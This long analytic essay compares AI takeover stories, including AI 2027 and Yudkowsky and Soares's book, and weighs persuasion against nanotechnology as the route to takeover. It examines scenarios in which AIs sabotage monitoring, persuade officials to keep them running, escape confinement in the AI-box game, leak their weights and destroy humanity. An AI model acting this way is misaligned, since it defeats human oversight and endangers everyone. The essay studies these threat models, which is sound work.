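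The two explanations also call for different precautions. Teaching ministers to recognise manipulation won't help much if they simply agree with an AI that isn't manipulating them. It would be better to decide in advance which decisions need an independent check, however good the AI's record. Against a manipulative AI, ministers need other sources of information and people who will argue the opposite case. An experiment could in principle separate the causes by giving some ministers the recommendation under the AI's name but in dull wording, and others the AI's full argument with no name attached.

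An AI may start trying to persuade people when they stop deferring to it. MIT's business school, Sloan, describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG by Kellogg, one of the school's professors, and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick. When the employees checked a language model's answers, it argued harder for its suggestions, even when those suggestions were wrong. This was a small study in one firm, but it raises the possibility that a minister might first face persuasion from an AI when questioning its advice.

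The best reply to the commenter is that control over advice is influence, whichever name is used. An AI that summarises the minister's papers and drafts the options can settle many decisions without changing any of the minister's beliefs. The post answers the comparison with human advisers by pointing out that an AI can do this in many offices at once. A biased human adviser usually reaches only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether to believe the advice. If a whole government uses one AI, a minister who doubts its advice may turn to a colleague who has consulted the same AI. The post suggests limiting the memory that copies of an AI share across government and getting rival AIs to expose one another's lies, but acknowledges that the rivals might collude or that people might not know which of them to believe.

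This reply is right about the danger, since the minister's country suffers just as much whether we call it deference or persuasion. But the word matters more when comparing stories. Officials in *AI 2027* accept Agent-5's recommendations mainly because they are excellent, so a reader who doesn't count deference as persuasion should lower persuasion's weight in that story from high to about medium. The committee and the generals would still need some persuading.

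Veld's story would keep its high rating. When Agent-4 first writes to foreign leaders, it has never advised them, so it has to argue its case rather than rely on a record of good advice. Deference matters only later, once some governments depend on Agent-4. By the end, the governments that consult it are making steadily worse decisions, while America, which consults the aligned Elara-3, is making better ones.

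## The view that writers wanted to avoid speculative physics

All three older stories in the comparison include tiny machines. Of the six recent ones, only Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives molecular machines an important role, and they appear late in it. This decline is more consistent than the rise of persuasion, which has high weight only in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Perhaps writers dropped the machines because readers kept objecting to them. A reader who doubts that self-copying machines are possible can reject a whole story for that reason. A story about persuasion avoids this objection because readers already accept that ministers take advice.

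### What Drexler proposed

The machines in the older stories come from the work of Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In 1981 he argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build machinery that holds reactive molecules in exact positions. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) calculated what such machinery might do.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Lego to explain mechanosynthesis in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on their book's website. Mixing and heating molecules, as a chemist does, is like shaking a bag of bricks so that some join up. Ribosomes in a living cell do better by following genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins, which is like joining small ready-made Lego models. A mechanosynthesis machine would put each brick exactly where the designer wanted it.

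Drexler chose designs he could analyse, even where better ones probably existed. His computers used sliding diamond rods because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronics. Another design was a gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, machines of this kind could copy themselves every hour using sunlight and air, much as trees make wood largely from air. At that rate, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day, which helps explain why some older plots end so suddenly.

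### Why protein is weaker than diamond

A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold the chain together, but its folds depend mostly on weaker attractions. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole (a standard quantity of bonds). A hydrogen bond takes about 10, and van der Waals forces, the faint attractions between neighbouring atoms, take 4 or less. Heat can therefore unfold a protein without breaking its chain. In diamond, every carbon atom has covalent bonds to four others, so there are no weakly held folds to come undone.

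Yudkowsky and Soares think life is built from protein because loosely folded molecules are easy for evolution to modify. A random mutation often produces a protein that does nearly the same job slightly better, while a change to a tightly bonded structure would less often be useful. An engineer doesn't have to rely on small random changes, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use stronger materials. They also point out that nature already has self-copying factories in algae, which run on sunlight, are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and can double in number in less than a day.

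In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth disputes much of this. The strength of a large object depends on how cracks spread through it as well as on its bonds, and bhauth notes that carbon fibre is stronger and more reliable than manufactured diamond film. The correction is fair but hardly affects a takeover plot because, as one commenter observed, tiny machines could eat a forest without being especially strong.

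The argument about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, is a stronger objection. In Yudkowsky's plots, proteins make the first machines, which make better ones until the AI has diamondoid. According to bhauth, enzymes can't easily make diamond because adding carbon to the crystal requires highly reactive molecules, which form only in extreme conditions that a microscopic system can't contain. Another commenter objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time, but later agreed that making diamond this way would be very hard. A carbon atom on a diamond surface already has three bonds that can't move, which rules out most of the usual ways of adding a fourth. An AI could perhaps build with some other material, but the writer would have to specify one.

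### Laboratory work on mechanosynthesis

A computational physicist who looked up "diamondoid bacteria" in 2023 found no scientific paper that used the phrase, which Yudkowsky seems to have invented in 2021. But there had been real research on building with diamond. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

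Nearly all its work consisted of calculations. In one study, the researchers simulated a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can hold the atoms only by bonding to them, so it may take them with it when it pulls away. The physicist compared this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall, and then ripping your hand away. The best version of the tool failed in four out of five simulations. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe.

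Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images of the surface, and switched to silicon. Moriarty concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", and guessed that at the current pace nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He added that nobody had yet used a microscope probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

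The field has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published new experiments in late 2025 and 2026, with Freitas and Merkle as co-authors. The researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by passing a tiny current between it and a sharp metal tip. Nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of such a tip are arranged, so it is an unreliable chemical tool. CBN instead moves a flat piece of silicon above a surface covered with specially designed upright molecules, each of which serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool.

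In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving two reactive spots. Then they removed the iodine atom that capped the tool, exposing its carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they pushed the silicon towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they drew the two apart, the bond between the tool and the carbon broke and the pair stayed on the silicon. They then used a fresh molecule to image the result.

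This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and added pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of placing all eight atoms without a mistake.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), shows how much depends on the tool. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. After the researchers replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 attempts at 77 degrees above.

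In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that mechanosynthesis would fail because of "sticky fingers", meaning that a tool could not reliably let go of what it carried. *Mechanosynthesis*, a review written for people interested in cryonics, concludes that in the limited systems tested, stickiness has proved to be a design problem and not a law of nature. That seems right, but the experiments don't answer bhauth's objection, because they take place in an extreme vacuum at very low temperatures, inside equipment far larger than a cell. A machine made of protein would have to do similar chemistry in much less convenient surroundings.

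They are also a long way from a nanofactory. CBN's tools perform one operation at a time, and the longest carbon chain so far has four atoms. Building something the size of the 3,500-atom gear two atoms at a time would take 1,750 steps. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, the chance of a perfect gear would be about 1 in 10^55. Even with 99.9% success per step, it would be only about 17%. The microscope can find mistakes, and Blue and colleagues corrected some by removing stray silicon atoms, so one error wouldn't necessarily ruin the product, but checking and correcting take time.

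The 2023 judgement that the field was nearly dead is therefore out of date, but most of the recent stories appeared while that judgement still looked reasonable. Writers in early 2025 could have found many calculations supporting molecular machines but almost no experiments.

### The old plot's first step comes true

In Yudkowsky's 2008 plot, the AI solves protein folding and has nanotechnology about a week later. AI has now largely solved protein folding, but no molecular factory has followed. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately, and newer programs design proteins that don't exist in nature.

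In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) celebrated the end of an obstacle that had held up the field for 40 years. He still expected much work to remain, from engineering whole systems of proteins to developing several further generations of materials and devices.

AlphaFold makes the plot harder to believe. In 2008 a reader might have supposed that protein folding was the hard part and that nanotechnology would follow quickly. By 2025 AlphaFold, a specialised program, had solved most of protein folding, but nobody had completed the remaining steps, which the story fits into a week. This doesn't refute the plot, because AlphaFold has no goals and doesn't think a million times faster than a person.

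How long the rest would take an AI depends on whether thinking or testing is slower. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck, so the pace would depend on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also see nanotechnology as mostly a thinking problem, and don't expect testing to take very long. The physicist who wrote the 2023 essay expected experiments to be the main obstacle. Somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time, and good simulations can take weeks even on a supercomputer. The troubles with diamond support the physicist, since years of calculation did not predict that the surface would be so hard to photograph.

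*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, says that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long AIs would need to develop a particular technology. It suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, which concerned solar power. A writer who wants molecular machines in a story must therefore choose a development time of a week, a year or a decade with very little evidence, and a careful reader will notice.

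### Yudkowsky changes the word

In reply to the 2023 essay, Yudkowsky said he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now tried to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria. He said the old word made people "panic" because nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically. He wanted them to think about small, tough, self-copying machines, but the word led them to argue about one material.

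The physicist wrote a second essay objecting that the new phrase, "covalently bonded bacteria", describes all bacteria, since ordinary ones are full of covalent bonds. Anyone who knew some chemistry would hear a basic mistake and might stop listening. Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams fastened together with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He was simplifying for a public that didn't know why flesh should be weaker than diamond.

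Both were partly right. Weak attractions do make many proteins easy to pull apart, as Yudkowsky said, but he had repeatedly described proteins as if their covalent bonds were negligible. It matters more for the history of takeover stories that he replaced the word but kept the same view of the technology.

He had good reason to worry about how it sounded. Émile Torres, a critic of people who warn about AI, had called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and used them as a reason to dismiss the danger. Yudkowsky had also guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cited this as an example of predicted catastrophes that never came, although it added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The review appeared after the book, so it can't have influenced the plot, but it shows the kind of criticism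 Yudkowsky and Soares could expect if nanotechnology came up.

Some readers had already drawn the same conclusion. In the comments on bhauth's post, one reader asked whether stories about nanotechnology were a good way to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. Another replied that the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and that audiences find Yudkowsky's scenarios harder to follow than those of Paul Christiano, who had described humans losing control without mentioning nanotechnology or biology.

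### Why Yudkowsky and Soares left it out

At the end of *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they deliberately chose a takeover story in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They think a superintelligence would defeat humanity even if such technology were impossible, so their argument doesn't depend on it. They kept the long discussion of it out of the book for the same reason.

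Their best guess is still that a superintelligence could work out something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses". They therefore wrote a story in which the AI is weaker than they think a real one would be. Readers who accept that this AI could win should also accept that a stronger one could.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book does end with molecular machines, along with artificial ribosomes, oceans boiled to cool computers, and hydrogen pulled out of stars for fuel. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe this chapter as their best guess about what physics allows, and admit that every technology in it is speculative. A sceptic who rejects the whole ending still has to explain how people would have stopped Sable earlier.

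The same concern for readers affected the story's pace. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have let them skip to the ending. They consider that entirely plausible, and compare it to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb, but they thought so sudden a leap would feel less believable in a story. The leap would have cut most of Sable's dealings with its users and paid helpers, so those scenes are poor evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares think a real AI would need so many people.

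The two writers called their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they had left out speculative physics. Their explanation is the best direct evidence for any of the four accounts, since they say what they left out and why. One of them also wrote the best-known nanotechnology plot, so he had clearly thought of that option.

Drexler has moved in the same direction for different reasons. He told readers of his 2024 article that for most practical purposes they could ignore its subject, because ordinary advances in robotics, manufacturing and automated research have broadly similar implications. He kept the sentence "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary" when he revised the piece as *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. Drexler was not giving advice on takeover stories, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he treats intelligence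 as a resource that people can steer, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. Still, if the engineer who made nanotechnology famous can leave it out of his argument about AI, other writers can too.

### Why the replacement should be persuasion

The wish to avoid speculative physics doesn't explain what a writer chooses in place of nanotechnology. Neither hacking nor releasing a disease requires new physics. Branwen wrote mainly about hacking, and Clymer used both hacking and mirror life. A commenter on bhauth's post listed what an AI could do without self-copying factories, starting with persuasion and threats but also including working with a dictator and controlling brains with engineered viruses.

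Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that persuasion was the obvious replacement either. They say that Sable has many options and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows one chosen arbitrarily.

This view is partly defensible because nanotechnology in the older plots both gave the AI a weapon and freed it from needing people. Disease or hacking can serve as the weapon but can't do the work of human laborers, so an AI without molecular machines needs human help for much longer.

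The physicist made a similar point in the discussion of the 2023 essay. A commenter had imagined a million superintelligences developing nanotechnology within a few years, with an obedient nation of humans working for them. The physicist asked why nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they could control people's minds well enough to prevent that. Anyone who takes the experimental difficulties seriously may find that even a nanotechnology story has to begin with an AI winning people over.

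But an AI that needs people can often pay or threaten them instead of persuading them. A wish to avoid speculative physics therefore explains the larger role of people in the newer plots much better than it explains the AI's use of persuasion.

Other writers may not have shared this motive. Yudkowsky and Soares were explaining their own story, in which persuasion has only medium weight. Persuasion matters more in *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo and colleagues were aiming for accuracy, so they couldn't leave out a technology they thought decisive just because readers would find it strange. To leave it out, they would have had to believe that it would arrive too late to matter or that the AI could win sooner without it.

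People who study AI have not generally given up on nanotechnology. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's view that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", possibly including molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. A forecaster who agrees with Cotra could still put advisers and robot factories first, because the AI has to survive until the new technologies are ready.

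## The view that the change is smaller than it looks

The other three accounts all assume that persuasion became much more important in takeover stories. A sceptic can object that people who worry about AI were writing about its ability to persuade long before 2024, and that some of the newer plots might end the same way without persuasion.

### Talking to an AI in a box

In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed computer with only a text channel to its programmers, because the programmers could refuse to let it out however clever it was. He offered to test this in what he called the AI-box experiment. He would play the AI, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who alone could release it.

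The players typed to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by then, Yudkowsky paid them $10, or $20 in the second game. He wrote fuller rules afterwards. Whoever plays the AI can lie, threaten and promise anything within the fiction, but can't offer the other player real money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including flat refusal. Only a voluntary release counts, so the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts blueprints for a nanotechnology factory, even though a real AI could use them to escape. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

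Yudkowsky won both games. People then offered him thousands of dollars to try again, and he played three more. He reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that he won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Other people have played since. The forum post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat, and Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

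Three wins in five games are weak evidence about AI, since both players were human, the gatekeepers were volunteers and nobody else knows what happened. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are better evidence of what he believed. He was defending the claim that an AI well beyond human level could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", which is far more than the plot of *AI 2027* requires. Yet when he drafted the protein plot, his best-known story, four years later, he left superpersuasion almost entirely out and gave the AI a single accomplice, whom it could simply pay.

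### A takeover by television

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opened his book *Life 3.0* with a plot that depends on persuasion far more than Yudkowsky's does. Nautilus published the story separately as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secretive group called the Omegas builds an AI, Prometheus, and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus starts with poor social skills but is good at programming AI, and improves itself several times in a day. It soon earns the Omegas $1 million a day from small online jobs done under fake identities.

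The Omegas then use it to make animated series. Prometheus watches a few hundred films, learns to predict how audiences will react, and makes better ones. After three months the business brings in more than $100 million a day. The Omegas also pass the AI's inventions to engineers, who think the research reports came from colleagues at another site.

Within a year of starting, the Omegas add free news channels, which they deliberately run at a loss. In divided countries they give each political faction its own channel, apparently under separate owners. They spend about a year earning viewers' trust before trying to change their minds. Films about accidental nuclear war build support for smaller arsenals. Online courses lead people through videos that each shift their views a little and make them want to watch the next. Parties that share the Omegas' seven slogans, which include tax cuts and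 open borders, win landslides in one country after another. Eventually an alliance of the Omegas' companies runs what amounts to a world government.

Persuasion has a high weight here because it involves most of the world's voters, goes on for years, and wins the elections the plan depends on. The Omegas also give people good reasons to support them. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of the world's people had been earning only about 4% of global income, so the companies could win them over by sharing a small part of their profits. The story also involves some force, since a few dictators hold out until coups or uprisings remove them.

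If the comparison of old and new plots includes Kastner's story about the chief executive, it should also include Tegmark's. The objection that Tegmark's story is a takeover by people, because the Omegas stay in charge of Prometheus, applies equally to Kastner's. Including Tegmark's story would give the older group a "high" rating from five years before ChatGPT.

### The warnings of 2020 and 2021

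Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about AI and persuasion in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), more than four years before *AI 2027*. He listed several kinds of software that might change minds, including news feeds, chatbots, and a "coach" that listens to a conversation and tells a human persuader what to try next. He expected these tools to improve gradually while people's defences improved too, so that society would get somewhat worse at reasoning without going mad. He thought even a tool that made requests only 30% more likely to succeed would be "a big deal".

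In this essay, the tools' users are mostly governments, companies and political movements. A reader objected that "AI takeover", a phrase in the subtitle, normally meant something else, and Kokotajlo agreed that the wording had been a mistake. The discussion below the essay does sketch a true takeover by persuasion, in which an AI persuades people to do its bidding and they become its soldiers, engineers and financiers. One group of humans appears to have conquered the rest, but the AI controls that group. The sketch is a few sentences long and doesn't explain how the AI persuades anybody.

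*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a year-by-year story in which political campaigns train AIs on whether their messages change people's opinions, and chatbots nudge users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, some of which complain that the system is unjust and say they want humans and AIs to live in harmony.

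No AI takes over in *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo said in a later comment that an AI does take over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he published the earlier years without it.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, published an essay on the risks of AI persuasion in late 2021. It counted an AI as highly persuasive only if someone who talked to it, after hearing that it might lie to them and could fake videos, still had a 50% chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source. Barnes doubted that short conversations would often have such effects, because evolution should have made it hard for untrustworthy strangers to manipulate people. The same argument is a reason to doubt that the box game shows what a real gatekeeper would do.

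Barnes was more worried about AIs that people talk to for months, as companions, tutors or assistants. These would take several years to spread, so they would matter only in a fairly slow takeoff. In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, people trust their assistants more than their friends on technical questions, and companies facing regulation win sympathy by having their companion bots say they are afraid of being shut down. Barnes wrote this nearly four years before users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o.

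Barnes also guessed that persuasion, as a separate threat, was about a tenth as large as misalignment. But in Barnes's estimate, perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that misaligned AI might cause would involve society-wide persuasion, and nearly all would involve some deception.

ChatGPT can't have inspired any of these works, which all came out before it. The chat-assistant account could be revised to start in 2020, because Kokotajlo and Barnes both wrote with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in mind. Both also mention Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot popular in China. Kokotajlo felt slightly bad about giving chatbots so large a part in his story until the public's response to ChatGPT confirmed an idea he already had. But even the revised account can't explain the box game or Tegmark's story, in which the AI makes television and never chats with the public.

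The dates are less of a problem for the explanation based on the adoption of AI in offices and government, because writers could predict that adoption long before it happened. But the dates do show that writers didn't need to see it happen to imagine an AI that people trusted too much.

### What the *AI 2027* team thought about superpersuasion

The second part of the sceptic's case comes from the team that wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known recent story. Scott Alexander, one of the team, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they debated whether to include superpersuasion at all. He says people "get really worked up about it" and that it made little difference to the plot. The team ended up weakly predicting that it was possible. Alexander thinks the outcome is "overdetermined", meaning that other causes would produce much the same outcome even if superpersuasion were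 impossible.

This recollection also counts against the idea that writers chose persuasion because readers would accept it more easily than nanotechnology. Readers may not object to an AI giving ministers ordinary advice, but the *AI 2027* team expected many objections to superpersuasion. Alexander feared that readers would imagine an AI with a godlike power to hypnotise everyone and then dismiss the whole idea.

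Alexander bases his argument that superpersuasion is possible on the spread of human talent. Few people are as charismatic as Bill Clinton or as fast as Usain Bolt. If the limit on running speed were just above what humans can manage, many good runners would be bunched near it. Instead Bolt stands out alone, about as far from the average as we should expect of the best of several billion people. Alexander thinks the same is true of charisma, so it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic human were at the limit of what is possible.

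The argument gives good reason not to assume that persuasive ability stops at the human maximum, but it doesn't show how far beyond that maximum it can go. Persuasion also depends on the listener. A president with a strong interest in refusing may turn down the best persuader in the world for the same reason he would turn down the second-best.

Alexander had already been sceptical about AI persuasion in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay on chatbot propaganda, which argued that once ten people are pitching an argument to different audiences, another hundred may not add much. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the predicted rise in AI propaganda among the things that Kokotajlo's 2021 story got wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "basically missed" it, though he thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted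 without anybody noticing. So enthusiasm for persuasion probably doesn't explain why *AI 2027* contains so much of it.

In the same list of lessons, Alexander predicts that AI will first frighten people with hacking. He also explains why AIs would get what they need for a robot economy. They would get money because investors would obviously want a share in a superintelligence. They would get factories because in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla put together. Governments would support them for fear of China. Alexander imagines one country whose economy grows by 50% a year because it automates fully, and another whose economy grows by 25% because it hesitates. If the two economies started at the same size, the first would be about 73% larger after three years. A government that understood this would have a reason to hurry even if no AI tried to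 persuade it.

However, Alexander is talking only about *super*persuasion. One of his reasons for expecting governments to cooperate is that politics is a skill that AIs can learn. An AI without superpersuasion could still be as persuasive as a good lobbyist, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think that would be enough for their plot. To find out whether the newer stories need persuasion, we have to remove ordinary persuasion from them too.

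### Two plots without persuasion

Suppose the AI's arguments, charm and slanted advice never change anyone's mind, but it keeps all its other abilities. It can still hack, hide evidence, pay people and give excellent advice, and people can still defer to it because its advice has been good.

| Story | Step in the plot | Without persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The committee lets Agent-5 keep running in late 2027 | Doubtful |
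| *AI 2027* | Officials accept almost all its advice by mid-2028 | Holds, through deference |
| *AI 2027* | Commanders take humans out of the loop | Less likely, though they still fear China |
| *AI 2027* | Governments create zones for robot factories | Holds, because of the arms race |
| *AI 2027* | Disease and drones kill everyone | Holds |
| Veld's Agent-4 | It escapes to cryptocurrency farms | Holds |
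| Veld's Agent-4 | More than a dozen countries start using it | Mostly fails |
| Veld's Agent-4 | Online accounts stir up hostility towards America | Fails |
| Veld's Agent-4 | Countries put it in charge of drones and missiles | Fails, except where it can hack them |
| Veld's Agent-4 | It gets a quarter of space in a deal | Probably fails |

Most of the plot of *AI 2027* would still work without persuasion. The doubtful step comes early, when people could still switch Agent-5 off. Agent-5's sabotage of the monitoring system would still hide the worst evidence from the committee, whose members already wanted to believe that all was well. But they had voted only 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. If nobody reassured them about Agent-5, they might well limit its access or shut it down, and none of the later steps would happen.

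*AI 2027* therefore doesn't need superpersuasion, but it may need a little ordinary persuasion at one critical moment. The obvious first targets are the leaders of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that an AI wouldn't find such people very hard to win over.

Another weak point comes when China offers large concessions in return for a pause. One reader who discussed the scenario online gave America more than a 10% chance of racing on without any manipulation by AI, which leaves plenty of room for America to pause instead. Still, an AI that had survived to that point would have other ways to delay or sabotage an agreement. On balance, the importance of persuasion in *AI 2027* looks closer to medium than high.

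Persuasion remains very important in Veld's story. Agent-4 can escape without persuading anyone, and it can still leak its own weights. A few governments that already hated or feared America might run the leaked model on their own initiative. But America has publicly condemned the model and threatened to punish anyone who hosts it, and Agent-4 can't respond. It would have very little computing power and few weapons to hack. Its Chinese ally, Deep-2, might still get something from the final negotiations, but Agent-4 would have almost nothing to bargain with.

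### How much of the change remains

The sceptic is right that the idea is old, but most of the older works don't tell a takeover story. The box game is a single conversation that ends when the AI gets out, which is where a takeover would begin. *Persuasion Tools* and Barnes's essay are mainly about what people might do with persuasive AI, and Kokotajlo left the takeover out of his 2021 story. Yudkowsky's example shows that someone can believe in persuasive AI without writing a plot about it.

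Tegmark's is the only complete plot among them. If it is counted, persuasion has a high weight in one of the four older stories and three of the six recent ones, or two if *AI 2027* is rated medium. If the true share were a quarter in both periods, six stories picked at random would include at least three with a high weight about 17% of the time. The stories are neither a random sample nor independent, so the ratings alone are poor evidence of any change.

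The sceptic's case against the newer plots is weaker, because a step can be unnecessary to the outcome and still take up most of the story. *AI 2027* explains in its introduction that its writers weren't aiming for any particular ending. Writers who work this way include a step because they think it would probably happen, whether or not the AI needed it. Kastner's switch from a military coup to a political rise left the same man in power, but the published version follows advisers and voters instead of soldiers.

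The space given to persuasion has therefore grown more than the AI's dependence on it. The people the AI persuades have also changed. Yudkowsky's boxed AI talks to one gatekeeper for an evening, while Tegmark and Kokotajlo's earlier writing is about mass audiences. In the three recent stories where persuasion is most prominent, the AI spends much of its effort advising or bargaining with officials and heads of government over weeks or years. Sotala's company adviser from 2018 comes close, but none of the older plots in the comparison includes such a story at length.

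Part of what looks like a change across the genre is Kokotajlo's older interest in persuasion reaching a large audience. He wrote about persuasion in 2020 and 2021, became somewhat less worried about propaganda, and then led the team behind *AI 2027*, in which mass persuasion is mostly in the background and the AI concentrates on a few powerful people.

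## Whether measured abilities justify putting persuasion first

If AIs were already much better at persuasion than at hacking or laboratory work, writers who built plots around it would simply be following the evidence. Researchers have now tested AIs at all three, but most of the persuasion experiments came out after the stories they might have inspired.

### How AIs came to beat champion debaters

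Writers in early 2025 had little reason to think AIs were unusually persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AIs were about as persuasive as humans on average. The results varied a lot with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), published six weeks after *AI 2027*, directly compared the persuasiveness of people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In ten-minute online debates, 900 people each defended an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated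 their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

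This looked like evidence that AIs win by tailoring their arguments to each person. However, the researchers later found a mistake in their calculations, and GPT-4 had not done significantly better with the personal details than without them (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026). The debate format was also odd for measuring persuasion, because people who have just argued for a position often become more attached to it. That tended to happen in every version except the one where GPT-4 had the personal details.

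Personal details made little difference in a much larger experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed 76,977 responses from UK adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that produced more claims also tended to make them less accurate.

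The experiment used fairly superficial information about users, such as their party and a short explanation of their opinion. An AI that had read a minister's email for a year would know far more. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about Agent-5, which wins over the committee in *AI 2027* because it knows exactly what would reassure its members.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of the same OpenAI model that differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Improving an AI's general capability may therefore increase its persuasiveness less than the choices its developers make late in training. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5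 points among people who initially disagreed.

An AI can be persuasive by this measure without being better than a good human. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outdid standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with a combined sample of 19,145, but advertisements can't respond to the people they are trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AIs with expert human persuaders. They offered the most persuasive experts prizes of up to £1,000 and collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

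| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen adults | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week to prepare | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
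| Debaters from the same group after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that revealed what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 points |

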